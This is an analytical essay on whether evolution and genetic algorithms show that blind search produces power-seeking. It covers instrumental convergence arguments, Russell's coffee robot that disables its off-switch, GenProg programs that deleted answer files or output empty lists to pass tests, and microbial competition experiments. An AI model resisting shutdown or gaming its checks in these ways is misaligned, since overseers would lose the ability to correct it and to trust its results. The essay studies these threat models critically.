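# Evolution and Genetic Algorithms as Evidence That Search Itself Produces Power-Seeking

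## What a search without an agent is, and what it is said to show

In evolution by natural selection, heritable traits spread through a population when their bearers leave more offspring than others do. A genetic algorithm is a computer program that imitates this process to find good solutions to an engineer's problem. Neither has intentions, but both sometimes produce things that take over or disable their competitors or the checks on them. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) describes a mutant of the bread mould *Neurospora* in which abnormal mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, take over from normal ones, apparently by suppressing their replication. In an experiment with GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, one candidate program deleted the files holding the correct answers, and the test then gave perfect scores to broken programs.

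Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence treat such cases as evidence for the general claim that searching for effective solutions produces power-seeking, even if nothing involved wants power. If so, a developer cannot avoid the danger just by building a system without ambition. What people select their systems for matters much more if the claim is false.

### Variation, inheritance and selection

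Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions: individuals in a population differ in body or behaviour, those differences go with different rates of survival and reproduction, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. While all three hold, the population evolves. Without variation, there are no differences to select among. Without differences in reproduction, the proportions change only by chance, and without inheritance, parents don't pass their advantages on to their offspring. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) called this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory, and then offered two new formulations of it.

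Natural selection doesn't require conflict. Lewontin pointed out that selection occurs even when two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, so long as their division times differ. Suppose one strain divides every 20 minutes and the other every 25. If they start in equal numbers, the ratio of fast to slow after t minutes is 2^(t/20 − t/25), which is 2^(t/100). After ten hours the fast strain outnumbers the slow one by 64 to 1, without having taken anything from it. So a process can fully satisfy the definition of natural selection without ever favouring variants that take from others.

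The conditions aren't limited to organisms either. Lewontin reported experiments in which Spiegelman and colleagues put a molecule of RNA into a tube with its chemical building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced mutants, some of which were copied faster. When the tube also contained an inhibitor, ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, the ratio of mutant to ordinary RNA grows about 42,000-fold in an hour. Without the inhibitor, both types doubled every 1.0 minutes, so the mutation gave no advantage.

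The contents of the tube supplied the selection criterion, which is whatever determines which variants persist. In nature the criterion is always copying success, but the environment determines which traits lead to it.

### How a genetic algorithm runs

In a genetic algorithm a person writes the criterion down. It takes the form of a fitness function, a piece of code that gives each candidate solution a score. The basic loop has five steps:

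1. The program creates a population of candidates, usually at random. Each is a string of symbols that encodes a solution, such as the dimensions of an antenna or the wiring of a circuit.
2. The fitness function scores every candidate.
3. The program picks parents, giving higher scorers a better chance. A common method draws a few candidates at random and keeps the best of them.
4. It makes offspring by splicing parts of two parents together (crossover) and changing a few symbols at random (mutation).
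5. The offspring replace some or all of the old population, and the program returns to step 2 until a score is good enough or time runs out.

In a toy problem, each candidate is a string of eight binary digits, and its score is the number of ones. The parents 11100100 and 01001111 score 4 and 5. If the program cuts both in the middle and joins the first half of each to the second half of the other, it gets 11101111, which scores 7, and 01000100, which scores 2. The weaker child will probably leave no descendants. If a mutation later flips the fourth digit of the stronger child, the string reaches the maximum score of 8 and the search ends.

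No part of this program plans a route to eight ones. Changes arise regardless of whether they help, and a change that would help only ten generations later does not raise a string's score now. The program copies the strings based only on their scores, whereas the bacteria copy themselves, and selection favors those that leave the most copies.

### Who or what might want something

Wanting here means having an internal state that represents a goal and guides action towards it. In any case of selection, up to three things might have such a state: the process, its product, and the person who set the criterion.

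Natural selection has no internal state of that kind. A genetic algorithm is a slightly harder case because its fitness function is an explicit standard that influences which candidates survive. But the function only ranks finished candidates, and the algorithm has no model of the world and takes no action in it to raise the scores. The engineer plainly wants something, which the fitness function expresses more or less well, but natural selection has no engineer.

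The products differ a great deal in how clearly they have goals. An evolved circuit need not contain anything that represents a goal. A chimpanzee wants food and rank by any ordinary standard. A bacterium falls somewhere between the two. It compares the sugar level around it now with the level a few seconds ago, and swims on if the level is rising. Most people would hesitate to call that a goal. But Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) describes the enactive approach, a school of cognitive science that considers a living cell a rudimentary agent because it senses its own condition and acts to keep itself going.

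Evolution has no wants, but a chimpanzee that fights its way to the top of a group does, and they may explain the fight. The mitochondria in the mould are better evidence for power-seeking without wanting, because nothing in that case has a goal at any level.

Biologists often write as if genes and natural selection had goals, saying that genes "try" to spread or that selection "favours" a trait. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of this habit. Taking what he called the intentional stance towards a thing means predicting its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and he considered the stance justified where the predictions succeed. Gardner (2019) adds that people solve logical problems far more easily when the problems concern agents with goals, so biologists who think this way notice patterns they would miss in equations for gene frequencies.

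The philosopher Samir Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* divides talk of agency in evolution into two types, as Robert Wilson explains in a review. Type 1 treats an evolved thing as the agent, for example by saying that a cactus has the goal of surviving and that its spines are a strategy. Type 2 treats natural selection itself as the agent. Okasha thinks type 1 talk about organisms is well grounded, but that type 2 talk often causes confusion. Even talk about organisms requires unity of purpose, which means that an organism's traits must have evolved because they serve one overall end, its fitness. Some genes break that unity, such as the mitochondrial genes that make certain flowering plants male-sterile and thereby promote their own transmission.

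According to Wilson's review, red fire ant workers with one genetic variant behead queens that carry only the rival variant. One can say that the gene has the goal of eliminating its competitor. One can also predict the same killings without mentioning a goal, by saying that the workers detect such queens, probably by smell, and kill them, which makes copies of the workers' variant more common.

Godfrey-Smith has called this talk of goals "Darwinian paranoia", though Veit notes in *Agential thinking* that Dennett found neither good examples nor an extended argument to support the charge. Defenders of such talk need not take it literally. According to a summary of Okasha's later paper *Concepts of Agency in Biology*, treating organisms "as if" they were agents leaves open whether they are. A report that a gene or program "seized control" is therefore not evidence that it wanted to.

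### Instrumental convergence, and the charge of projection

The argument that these cases are meant to support began with machines that have goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will protect themselves and acquire resources unless someone explicitly counteracts this. His example in a talk from the same year was a chess robot. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so being switched off is a very bad outcome by the standard of its goal, and it will act to prevent that. It will also try to get space, time, matter and energy, because they help with almost any goal. Omohundro said it made no difference whether the builders used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, but his argument assumes throughout that the system has a goal.

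In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named the idea instrumental convergence. Some intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns, for example, because not filing would get in the way of nearly everything else they want, not because they have a drive to file.

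Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, puts this half-formally. Let U be a goal, written as a function that assigns a number to each outcome, and let π be a plan. A capable agent picks the plan with the highest expected value of U:

π\* = argmax over π of E[U | π]

Let X be a class of plans, such as all plans that involve gathering resources. X is convergent if π\* falls inside X for most choices of U, even though U itself never mentions X. Similarly, people buy plane tickets because they want to travel, not because they value tickets. To establish that X is convergent, one has to show that for most choices of U, no plan outside X does better than the best plan inside it. Showing that gathering resources beats doing nothing is not enough.

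Philosophers still disagree about how much of this is true. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) concludes that the claim about power has at least some truth but may predict little, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing the agent's goals. Other philosophers, such as Gallow and Thorstad, doubt that the existing arguments, including several mathematical theorems, support the claim at all.

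A different objection, made by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), is that the idea projects human drives onto machines. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in the history of primates, but that intelligence no more generates that drive than horns do. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, they said, and AI systems never went through natural selection. The philosopher Maarten Boudry made the same objection in Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* (2026). His chess example contradicts Omohundro's, since no chess engine resists being switched off when it is about to deliver mate. The comparison is a little unfair, because Omohundro's robot can foresee the effects of being unplugged, while an ordinary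 engine models only the board. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that people don't behave as the argument assumes either, since someone who goes to fetch a cup of coffee doesn't first try to accumulate all the resources in the world.

The AI researcher Stuart Russell had also used a coffee example to answer LeCun, in a 2019 exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. In his simple decision problem, a machine gets reward only for fetching coffee, a human might switch the machine off, and a button disables the human. The optimal solution includes pressing the button, however small the risk of being switched off, provided that pressing it carries no penalty. Russell stressed that the machine needs no survival instinct or desire for power. It does still have the goal of fetching coffee, which it pursues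 optimally. A critic can reply that real machines are not like that, and that imagining they are is the projection at issue.

### Why cases without an agent look like an answer

The example of mitochondria seems to avoid this reply. Nobody thinks mitochondria desire anything, so the argument can't depend on projecting a human motive onto them. If control still appears, it must come from something other than a motive. Arbital's entry allows that an AI system could similarly come to acquire more computing power without understanding anything about it, if training reinforces whatever preceded success.

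But natural cases are a weaker answer than they first appear, because the critics already accept them. Zador and LeCun say that the survival instinct came from natural selection. Boudry concedes that an unsupervised Darwinian contest among AI systems would breed machines that resist being switched off. These critics would also predict a takeover in a mould, since the criterion there is success at copying. The cases that could challenge their view are engineered ones, in which control appears even though a person set a criterion unrelated to survival.

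Eric Drexler, a longtime writer on advanced technology, states the opposing principle most directly in *The Resource Frame* (2026), where he argues that what survives depends on what does the selecting. Developers select AI systems for performing tasks, so he thinks a foundational drive to survive does not emerge by default. He accepts Bostrom's thesis only for systems that act on final goals, not for those that can merely reason about them.

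Blind search also differs from planning, as Omohundro notes in his talk. Evolution puts pressure only on weaknesses that competitors are exploiting at the time, whereas a machine that examines its own design can consider every weakness it might ever have. A planner might therefore seek control in situations where evolution would never produce that behavior, so its absence in an evolved population is only limited reassurance about planners. For the same reason, it is risky to infer what a planner will do from what blind selection has produced.

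### Three strengths of the claim

People who cite evolution in this debate do not always mean the same thing. The claim about search comes in at least three strengths.

The *possibility claim* is that selection can produce control-seeking outcomes, meaning products of selection that gain resources, disable rivals or checks, or secure their own continuation beyond what their task needs. One clear case would prove the claim. The mould comes close, though Lewontin's "apparently" leaves some doubt.

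The *tendency claim* is that selection tends to produce such outcomes for most criteria. To support it, someone would have to decide what to count and then count it. Tarsney faces the same problem with goals, and handles it by imagining an agent whose goal is drawn at random in a way that treats all outcomes alike. Engineers don't choose fitness functions that way, and natural selection has one criterion across a great many environments. Anecdotes are also poor evidence for a tendency, because people write up the program that deleted its answer files but seldom write up a run in which a program slowly got better at its job.

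The *search-alone claim* is that control-seeking outcomes come from the search itself, not from the criterion or the source of the variants. The source matters because variants are not always random. When a language model trained on human writing proposes them, its proposals may already include the idea of cheating a test. To test the claim, an experimenter would run the same search with different criteria and different sources of variants, then vary the search's strength with everything else fixed. If control-seeking appears under some criteria and not others, as the mutant's advantage in Spiegelman's tubes depended on the inhibitor, then the criterion explains much of the outcome. On the site TurnTrout, Turner, an AI researcher whose doctorate was on this question, rejects the closely related claim that instrumental convergence arises from "reality / plan-space itself", independently of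 how an AI makes its decisions.

The possibility claim alone doesn't justify a warning to AI developers. Developers choose their criteria, and the fact that some criterion produced a takeover gives them no reason to expect that theirs will.

### Three questions to put to each case

For the mitochondria, control was very nearly part of the criterion. They compete for a share of the copies inside a cell, and suppressing the copying of others directly raises that share. GenProg judged programs by whether their output matched a stored answer. Deleting anything was not part of that criterion, but the programs had access to the answer files.

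Whether control appears can depend on the selection criterion. Lewontin describes another fungus, *Aspergillus*, in which a mutant particle called red also spreads at the expense of the normal type within cells. Fungi that carry only the mutant die, so selection among whole organisms opposes the takeover that selection among particles favours. In the GenProg case, a small change to the test would probably have been enough to prevent the deletion. If the test had treated a missing answer file as a failure, deleting the file would have earned no credit.

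We also need to know how many comparable runs or lineages lack the behavior. Chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that capture light, also carry their own DNA, and a single cell can contain both normal and defective ones. In the willowherb *Epilobium* the two kinds pass to daughter cells about equally often, and as of 1970 Lewontin knew of no evidence that one kind of chloroplast out-copied another. So organelles with the opportunity to take over a cell don't always do so. The GenProg story includes no such comparison, which would require knowing in how many other runs the programs could access their answer files, and in how many of those the files survived.

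### Score exploits and control

People easily confuse the result of another GenProg experiment with power-seeking. GenProg had to repair a program that sorted lists, and the fitness function checked whether the output was in order. GenProg arrived at a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order.

That is a score exploit, a solution that earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The program satisfied a badly written test without gaining resources or disabling anything. Deleting the answer files was also a score exploit, but it was a control-seeking outcome as well, because it disabled the check. However, the deletion gave every candidate a perfect score, so the candidate that deleted the files gained no advantage over the others.

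The mitochondria are the reverse case. They disable their rivals, but nobody designed a test for them, so there is no score to exploit. An exploit on its own is evidence that the fitness function failed to capture what its writer meant. It is evidence about power only when the easiest way to get a high score is to gain control of something, and how often that happens depends a good deal on what the experimenter left accessible.

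## Theory and laboratory tests of when competition favours taking resources

The oldest general argument that selection rewards taking resources is about energy. The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann had remarked that living things compete above all for available energy, meaning energy that can still do work. In 1922 the mathematician and physical chemist Alfred Lotka built on this remark. In a passage reprinted in neoscenes' *natural selection*, he concluded that the advantage must go to organisms whose "energy-capturing devices" are best at directing energy towards the survival of the species. If this held everywhere, evolution would be a search that reliably produces greedy organisms, and their greed could not be attributed to a motive.

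Hall and McWhirter (2023) explain in *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics* that Lotka claimed selection increases the flow of energy through living systems only while some energy and matter are unused, and only as far as other constraints allow. In an addendum, he proposed that where energy is scarce, the advantage goes instead to the organism that uses it most efficiently.

The ecologist Howard Odum and the physicist Richard Pinkerton developed this in 1955 into what Odum later called the maximum power principle. Power is energy per unit of time, and they thought the systems that prevail are those that get the most useful power, even if this makes them less efficient. One of their models was a pulley on which a falling weight lifts a load. If the load is almost as heavy as the weight, the pulley wastes little energy but takes a very long time. If the load is tiny, it rises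 quickly, but the pulley does little useful work. The pulley does the most useful work per second when the weight is about twice the load, and about half the energy then turns into heat.

The evidence for the principle is thin. Hall and McWhirter are sympathetic to it, but they report that Odum never really tested it and sometimes said a direct test might be impossible. In the most direct attempt they describe, Nancy Harris, Hall and Ariel Lugo measured photosynthesis and respiration at different heights on a mountainside in Puerto Rico's Luquillo forest. They had predicted that net photosynthesis, the energy left after the trees' own respiration, would peak partway up, and it did. But heat raises respiration near sea level and cloud cuts the light near the top, so one would expect a peak in between whether or not selection maximises power. The survey also didn't test variants in competition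 with each other. Hall and McWhirter also cite the winding paths of streams and the growing horsepower of engines, but neither is a test of natural selection, because streams don't reproduce and people choose their engines.

### The R* rule

Ecologists have a rival rule that makes sharper predictions and applies most naturally to the chemostat, a stirred vessel of fixed volume. Fresh nutrient solution flows in at a steady rate, and the mixture of cells and leftover nutrient flows out at the same rate. The solution contains plenty of everything the cells need except one limiting nutrient. Hsu (1993) surveys the mathematics in *Models in Microbial Ecology and Related Problems*.

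Let R be the concentration of the limiting nutrient in the vessel. Cells grow faster when there is more of it, up to a maximum rate m, and they reach half that maximum when R equals K. Their growth rate is then mR/(K + R). The outflow removes a fraction D of the vessel's contents per hour, called the dilution rate. A population of N cells therefore changes at the rate

dN/dt = N [mR/(K + R) − D]

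The population holds steady when growth equals loss:

mR/(K + R) = D, so mR = DK + DR, so R\* = KD/(m − D)

Cells multiply and deplete the nutrient when its concentration is above R\*, and they wash out faster than they divide when it is below, which lets the nutrient recover. When a type grows alone, the nutrient therefore settles at that type's R\*, provided that m is greater than D and the inflow is richer than R\*. When two types share the vessel, the one with the lower R\* can still grow at concentrations where the other shrinks. Hsu gives the theorem that, from any starting mixture, the nutrient settles at the lower R\* and the type with the higher R\* dies out. Hsu calls R\* the break-even concentration, and the name R\* comes from the ecologist David Tilman.

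Suppose type A has m = 1.0 and K = 2, and type B has m = 0.8 and K = 0.5. A has the higher maximum rate, but B does better when the nutrient is scarce.

| Dilution rate D | R\* of A | R\* of B | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.17 | B |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.83 | B |
| 0.75 | 6.00 | 7.50 | A |

At D = 0.2, A alone holds the nutrient at 0.50. A few cells of B added to the vessel grow at 0.8 × 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.40 per hour and wash out at 0.20, so they double about every three and a half hours. As they multiply, the nutrient falls towards 0.17. At that level A grows at only 0.08 per hour, and its numbers halve every five or six hours. The two values of R\* are equal when 2D/(1 − D) = 0.5D/(0.8 − D), which gives D ≈ 0.73. Above that, A wins, because cells have to divide fast to stay in the vessel.

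At low dilution rates, B takes over the whole vessel because it can survive on less nutrient than A. B doesn't hoard nutrient or do anything to A. A starves because the nutrient left in the water is too little for it to live on. B isn't quite showing restraint, since it also feeds faster than A when nutrient is scarce. Someone who knew only that A grows faster on a rich diet would have wrongly expected A to win.

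In *The R\* rule and energy flux in a plant-nutrient ecosystem*, Ju and DeAngelis (2008) compare the R\* rule with the maximum energy flux principle, under which the species with the highest energy intake should do best. They write that simple models support the R\* rule and suggest that it overrides the energy flux principle. They add that nearly all the evidence for the R\* rule comes from microbial systems, mainly bacteria and plankton.

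Hsu describes the best-known test, by Hansen and Hubbell. They first grew each competitor alone, with the amino acid tryptophan as the limiting nutrient, and measured its m and K so that they could predict the winner before the competition began. One contest was between a strain of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* and a strain of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Another was between two variants of the same *E. coli* strain, each resistant to a different antibiotic. In both cases the predicted winner won, even though they started with far less of it than of its rival. They then ran the two *E. coli* variants again with enough of one antibiotic to bring their break-even levels very close together. Neither variant drove the other out during the 120-hour run.

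This is strong evidence, because the predictions came from measurements on each type alone. But the setting is about as simple as competition gets. Hsu's survey includes several changes that can let both types persist, such as a fluctuating nutrient supply or a nutrient gradient along a chain of connected vessels. Even in a plain chemostat, the theory's predictions are sometimes wrong. According to the formula, the dilution rate at which the winner changes doesn't depend on the nutrient concentration in the inflow. Miyazaki, Takeya and colleagues tested this with a cyanobacterium and a green alga in *Effects of Ammonium Concentration and Dilution on the Competition*, and found that this rate changed with the ammonium concentration.

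### Why selection can favour waste

The formula for R\* does not include the yield, Y, which is the mass of cells produced per gram of nutrient. In a steady chemostat the mass of cells per litre is Y × (inflow concentration − R\*), so yield affects how large the population is but not which type wins. Suppose the inflow contains 10 grams of sugar per litre, and one type has a yield of 0.5 and an R\* of 0.5. It will settle at 4.75 grams of cells per litre. If a mutant then appears with a yield of only 0.2 but a slightly lower R\* of 0.4, selection favours the mutant, and the population falls by about 60%, to 1.92 grams per litre.

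Real cells face a similar choice. Pfeiffer, Schuster and Bonhoeffer (2001) argued in *Cooperation and competition in the evolution of ATP-producing pathways* that organisms living on ready-made food generally have to trade how fast they make ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells, against how much they get from each unit of food. A cell that makes ATP quickly and wastefully may outcompete neighbours that share its food supply, so they describe the slow, efficient method as a form of cooperation.

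Baker's yeast is the standard example. It gets about 18 molecules of ATP from each molecule of glucose by respiration, which uses oxygen, and only 2 by fermentation (Pfeiffer and Morley, 2014, *An evolutionary perspective on the Crabtree effect*). When sugar is plentiful, the yeast ferments some of it even if oxygen is available. Respiration needs membrane space and enzymes that take a lot of resources to make, so a cell can only respire so much. Fermenting the rest gives the cell more ATP per hour but wastes most of the energy in that sugar. When researchers raise the dilution rate in a chemostat past a critical point, the yeast starts to ferment, and its yield falls from about 0.5 grams of cells per gram of sugar to less than 0.2.

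Selection doesn't work against this waste, because neighbours can eat the sugar that an efficient cell leaves behind before that cell or its descendants do. The fast cell gets the whole benefit of its speed, but its waste leaves less sugar for every cell in the vessel. Garrett Hardin called this pattern the tragedy of the commons in 1968. In his example, herders each gain by adding animals to a shared pasture until overgrazing destroys it.

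It is less certain that speed is the reason yeast ferments. An alternative hypothesis is that yeast makes alcohol to poison its competitors and consumes the alcohol later. Fermentation would then be much closer to control-seeking, because it would have spread by disabling rivals. Pfeiffer and Morley doubt that poisoning is needed to explain fermentation. As far as they know, yeast kept for long periods without microbial competitors has not lost the trait, and fermentation starts at sugar levels too low to produce a toxic amount of alcohol.

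But competition does seem to select for yeast that makes more alcohol and eliminates rivals faster. *Coevolution with bacteria drives the evolution of aerobic fermentation in Lachancea kluyveri* describes an experiment in which some populations of this yeast evolved alone and others evolved alongside five species of bacteria in turn, each more tolerant of alcohol than the last. After about 720 generations, both groups made more alcohol than their ancestor, but the yeast that had evolved with bacteria made significantly more. It also eliminated a test bacterium in 16 to 29 hours, while the ancestor and the yeast that had evolved alone took 56 to 60.

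The conflict between fast and efficient types may also be less common in nature than the theory suggests. *Niche-driven evolution of metabolic and life-history strategies in natural and domesticated populations* reports that the trade-off between sugar uptake and yield is common in low-glucose media but did not appear across a varied panel of yeast strains in 15% glucose. The two extreme strategies also seem to persist in different habitats, so they seldom meet. Selection sometimes favours efficiency instead. *Evolutionary pressures on microbial metabolic strategies in the chemostat* describes experiments at low dilution rates in which microbes evolved from mixed metabolism to pure respiration, and their yield rose. Lotka's addendum about scarcity fits these results better than his main claim does.

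### Competing yeasts and competing roots

Craig MacLean and Ivana Gudelj tested the conflict directly in 2006. They competed two strains of yeast that were identical apart from the genes that determine how they use sugar. One strain took sugar in slowly and extracted all the energy it could, while the other took it in fast and only partly broke it down. Under the simple theory, the wasteful strain should win in a well-mixed population, since nothing there stops it from taking the sugar that the efficient strain leaves. According to Innovations Report's *Survival of the selfless*, the researchers were surprised to find that it didn't, and that the two strains could coexist over the long term.

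Further experiments and modelling suggested that this happened because the fast strain takes up sugar faster than it can process it. Toxic by-products then build up inside its cells, and it gets less energy from the sugar as a result. A later review, *The tragedy of the commons in microbial populations* (2008), describes this as a disadvantage of fast metabolism that depends on population density and gives each type an advantage when it is rare. MacLean and Gudelj also found conditions in which one strain excluded the other. The outcome depended on how the environment varied in space and time, so neither the wasteful nor the thrifty strategy was better in general.

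Plants provide a test outside microbiology. Gersani, Brown and colleagues predicted in *Tragedy of the commons as a result of root competition* that plants sharing soil would grow more roots and produce less seed than plants with their own soil, even with the same space and nutrients per plant. An example with invented numbers is a plant that has one unit of soil to itself and grows an amount x of root. It takes up x/(1 + x) of the nutrients, uses 0.25 to grow each unit of root, and puts the rest into seed. It produces the most seed, 0.25, at x = 1.

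Now let two plants share two units of soil. A plant with roots x₁, next to one with roots x₂, gets

x₁/(1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2) − 0.25x₁

Part of what each extra root brings in would otherwise have gone to the neighbour. When both plants have x = √3, or about 1.73, neither can gain by changing only its own roots. Each then has 0.20 left for seed. They have grown 73% more root and have 20% less left for seed, and either would have even less if it alone cut back.

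Gersani and colleagues grew soybeans in a glasshouse, either singly as "owners" or in pairs that shared twice the space. University of Texas at Austin's *Competitive games among plants* reports that the sharing plants put more into fine roots and less into seeds, as the model predicted. Ecologists have widely cited the result as a tragedy of the commons in plants.

However, a plant in a shared pot has not only a neighbour but also twice as much soil for its roots as an owner has, and either difference might explain the extra roots. *Challenging the tragedy of the commons in root competition* compared plants in pots with and without partitions, and found that they did equally well with and without a root competitor. Substances released by the roots appeared to inhibit root growth in the smaller partitioned spaces. With activated carbon in the soil, the partitioned plants did better than those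 with a competitor. The proposed explanation was self-inhibition in small spaces and inefficient placement of roots in large ones, neither of which involves competing for a common resource.

A later growth-room experiment with soybeans found that plants with neighbours invested more in roots, as Gersani's model predicts, but they reproduced no less and grew more. The extra root growth may therefore be real, but researchers still dispute whether it reduces seed production, which it must do to be a tragedy of the commons.

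### When restraint wins

Whether selection favours restraint depends largely on who benefits from it. Under W. D. Hamilton's rule, a standard result in evolutionary biology, a trait spreads if rb > c, where c is the number of offspring its bearer loses, b is the number others gain, and r measures how much more likely the recipients are to carry the same gene than a random member of the population. If a cell gives up one offspring by eating slowly, and its neighbours gain three from the food it leaves, restraint spreads when r is above one third. In a well-mixed vessel of unrelated strains, r is close to zero, so this restraint would not spread.

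*Social evolution theory for microorganisms* cites a 2004 experiment by Griffin, West and Buckling on *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. These bacteria release molecules that gather scarce iron, and any nearby cell can use it. The experimenters showed that relatedness determined how far cheats, which release none of these molecules, could spread.

Spatial structure often has the same effect, because daughter cells stay near their parents. Pfeiffer, Schuster and Bonhoeffer concluded that slow, efficient ATP production may evolve in structured environments for this reason. *Spatial self-organization favors heterotypic cooperation over cheating* describes a three-dimensional simulation in which cheaters had a built-in growth advantage over cooperators. Cooperators still did better than cheaters as long as the community kept its spatial arrangement, but disrupting that arrangement removed their advantage.

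An experimenter can go further and remove the shared food supply. Pfeiffer and Morley point out that selecting for high yield is much harder than selecting for fast growth, because in an ordinary flask the fastest-growing cells eat everyone's food. In *Availability of public goods shapes the evolution of competing metabolic strategies* (2013), Bachmann, Fischlechner and colleagues solved this problem by growing the bacterium *Lactococcus lactis* in an emulsion of tiny droplets, which keeps the food in each droplet separate. A cell that eats wastefully in its own droplet runs out sooner and leaves fewer descendants, without depriving cells in other droplets. Separating the food was enough to change which strategy evolution favoured, even though the cells were still competing to leave the most copies.

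A parasite has a different reason for restraint, since a dead host usually stops spreading it. In a textbook model, one infected host infects β/(μ + α) new hosts, where β is the transmission rate, μ is the host's ordinary death rate and α is the extra death rate caused by the parasite. Suppose that faster exploitation raises transmission with diminishing returns, so that β is proportional to √α. If μ is 0.01 per day, a parasite with α = 0.01 infects 25% more hosts than one with α = 0.04, although the harsher one spreads twice as fast while its host lives. Too much restraint also reduces spread, and a parasite with α = 0.0025 infects only as many hosts as the one with α = 0.04. The argument fails when several strains share a host, because a strain that exploits the host faster then outcompetes a restrained one inside it.

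Cooperation can involve harming rivals. *Putting theory to the test*, by Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster, lists ways microbes keep cheaters in check, and one is to poison them. In this case, disabling a rival protects a shared resource.

### Selection need not maximise anything

Evolution does not always climb towards higher fitness, so one cannot simply ask whether organisms at the top of a fitness hill control a lot of resources. In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran showed that selection can lower a population's average fitness when fitness depends on two genes together, even in a constant environment. The basic chemostat is a special case that does have something like a hill, since each successful invader lowers R\*.

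In a simple version, organisms have one copy of each gene. Combinations AB and ab have fitness 1, and the mismatched combinations Ab and aB have fitness 0.5. A population that is half AB and half ab has an average fitness of 1. Half of all random matings are between AB and ab, and if the genes shuffle freely, half the offspring of those matings are mismatched. So a quarter of the next generation has fitness 0.5, and the average falls to 0.875. Selection removes some of the mismatched offspring, but sexual reproduction breaks up good combinations faster than selection can restore them, so the average falls again in the following generation, to about 0.84.

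Fitness can also depend on which competitors are present. Pfeiffer and Morley describe three strains of bacteria that beat one another in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. A strain that makes a toxin beats a sensitive strain. A resistant strain then beats the toxin producer, because it is safe from the toxin and doesn't use resources to make it. Once the toxin producers are gone, resistance uses resources without any benefit, so the sensitive strain beats the resistant one. Disabling rivals therefore succeeds at one stage of the cycle but fails at the next, and selection doesn't converge on any strain because none is best overall.

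Selection can destroy the population in which it acts. Schuster, Foxall and colleagues (2017) set out the theory in *Tragedy of the Commons in the Chemostat*, and Lynn and colleagues tested it with *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* living on gelatin. The bacteria must release enzymes to digest gelatin outside the cell, and any nearby cell can absorb the products. The cheaters in the experiment lacked the gene *lasR*, made none of these enzymes, and barely grew on gelatin alone.

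Suppose the available food would allow growth at rate F, and cooperators give up a fraction Q of that growth to make enzymes. Cooperators then grow at (1 − Q)F and cheaters at F, while both wash out at rate D. The logarithm of the ratio of cheaters to cooperators rises at rate QF, so cheaters gain share whenever there is food and cooperators are making enzymes, even if the whole population is shrinking. As the cooperators' share shrinks, the supply of enzymes falls, and then the supply of food, until F drops below D and the whole population washes out.

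In two chemostats that started with only cooperators, the population settled at an optical density, a measure of how cloudy the cells make the liquid, of about 0.30. Lynn and colleagues then ran four chemostats that started with 10% cheaters. Over about eight days of flow, the density in three of them fell below what the instruments could detect, and cheaters made up around 80% of the cells. In the fourth, the cheaters dwindled and a thin population survived at a density of about 0.05. Lynn and colleagues attributed the differences between vessels to new mutations. Mathematicians who extended the 2017 theory had already found that cooperators can avoid collapse and exclude the cheaters if they evolve a lower break-even concentration, which is consistent with the R\* rule.

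These cheaters spread by avoiding a burden, without seizing anything or attacking other cells, and ended up with less than they would have had in a vessel full of cooperators. Such a collapse is evidence that selection can favour harmful behaviour, but poor evidence that it leads to power. Direct demonstrations of collapse are also rare, partly because cells in a flask or on a plate stop growing when the food runs out but don't wash away. Lynn and colleagues mention only two earlier examples, one involving bacteria that fail to form spores and another involving floating mats of bacteria that fall apart.

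### Copying already requires resources

All of these experiments selected for success at leaving copies, and an organism cannot copy itself without matter and energy. Hall, in a passage that he and McWhirter quote, argues for the maximum power principle on the grounds that energy can serve whatever need an organism has, so the most energy allows the most reproduction, "which is, after all, what natural selection is based on". This link between energy and reproduction is a serious confound for the claim that search itself produces power-seeking. In the chemostat equation, the nutrient concentration R determines how fast a type multiplies, so selecting for multiplication already selects for feeding, and we should expect the winners to be good at it.

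A single criterion can't show what holds for most criteria, though someone who believes in instrumental convergence might cite copying as another example of resources being useful. Copying is also an unusual criterion, because it uses more resources the more it succeeds and is never finished. A program that sorts lists does not need more memory or electricity each time it gets a higher score, and its task is finished once the list is in order.

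The results also varied a great deal under this one criterion, although it favours acquisition about as strongly as any could. B beat A in slow-flowing water but lost in fast-flowing water, wasteful yeast failed to displace efficient yeast in a well-mixed population, and *Lactococcus* evolved differently once each cell had its own food. Separating the effect of search from the effect of needing food would require selecting among candidates that don't have to supply the resources for their own copies. A genetic algorithm does this, since the computer copies candidates by score alone, whatever they have acquired. If those candidates still came to acquire resources, the need for resources to make copies could not be the explanation.

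## What living things show about control and its loss

A gene doesn't have to find the materials for its own copies, because the cell supplies them. So genes inside one animal, unlike the yeasts and bacteria, don't compete directly for food. In most sexually reproducing species, a parent has two versions of each gene and passes each version to about half its offspring. Biologists call DNA a selfish genetic element if it is passed on more often than this and either harms the organism or does nothing for it.

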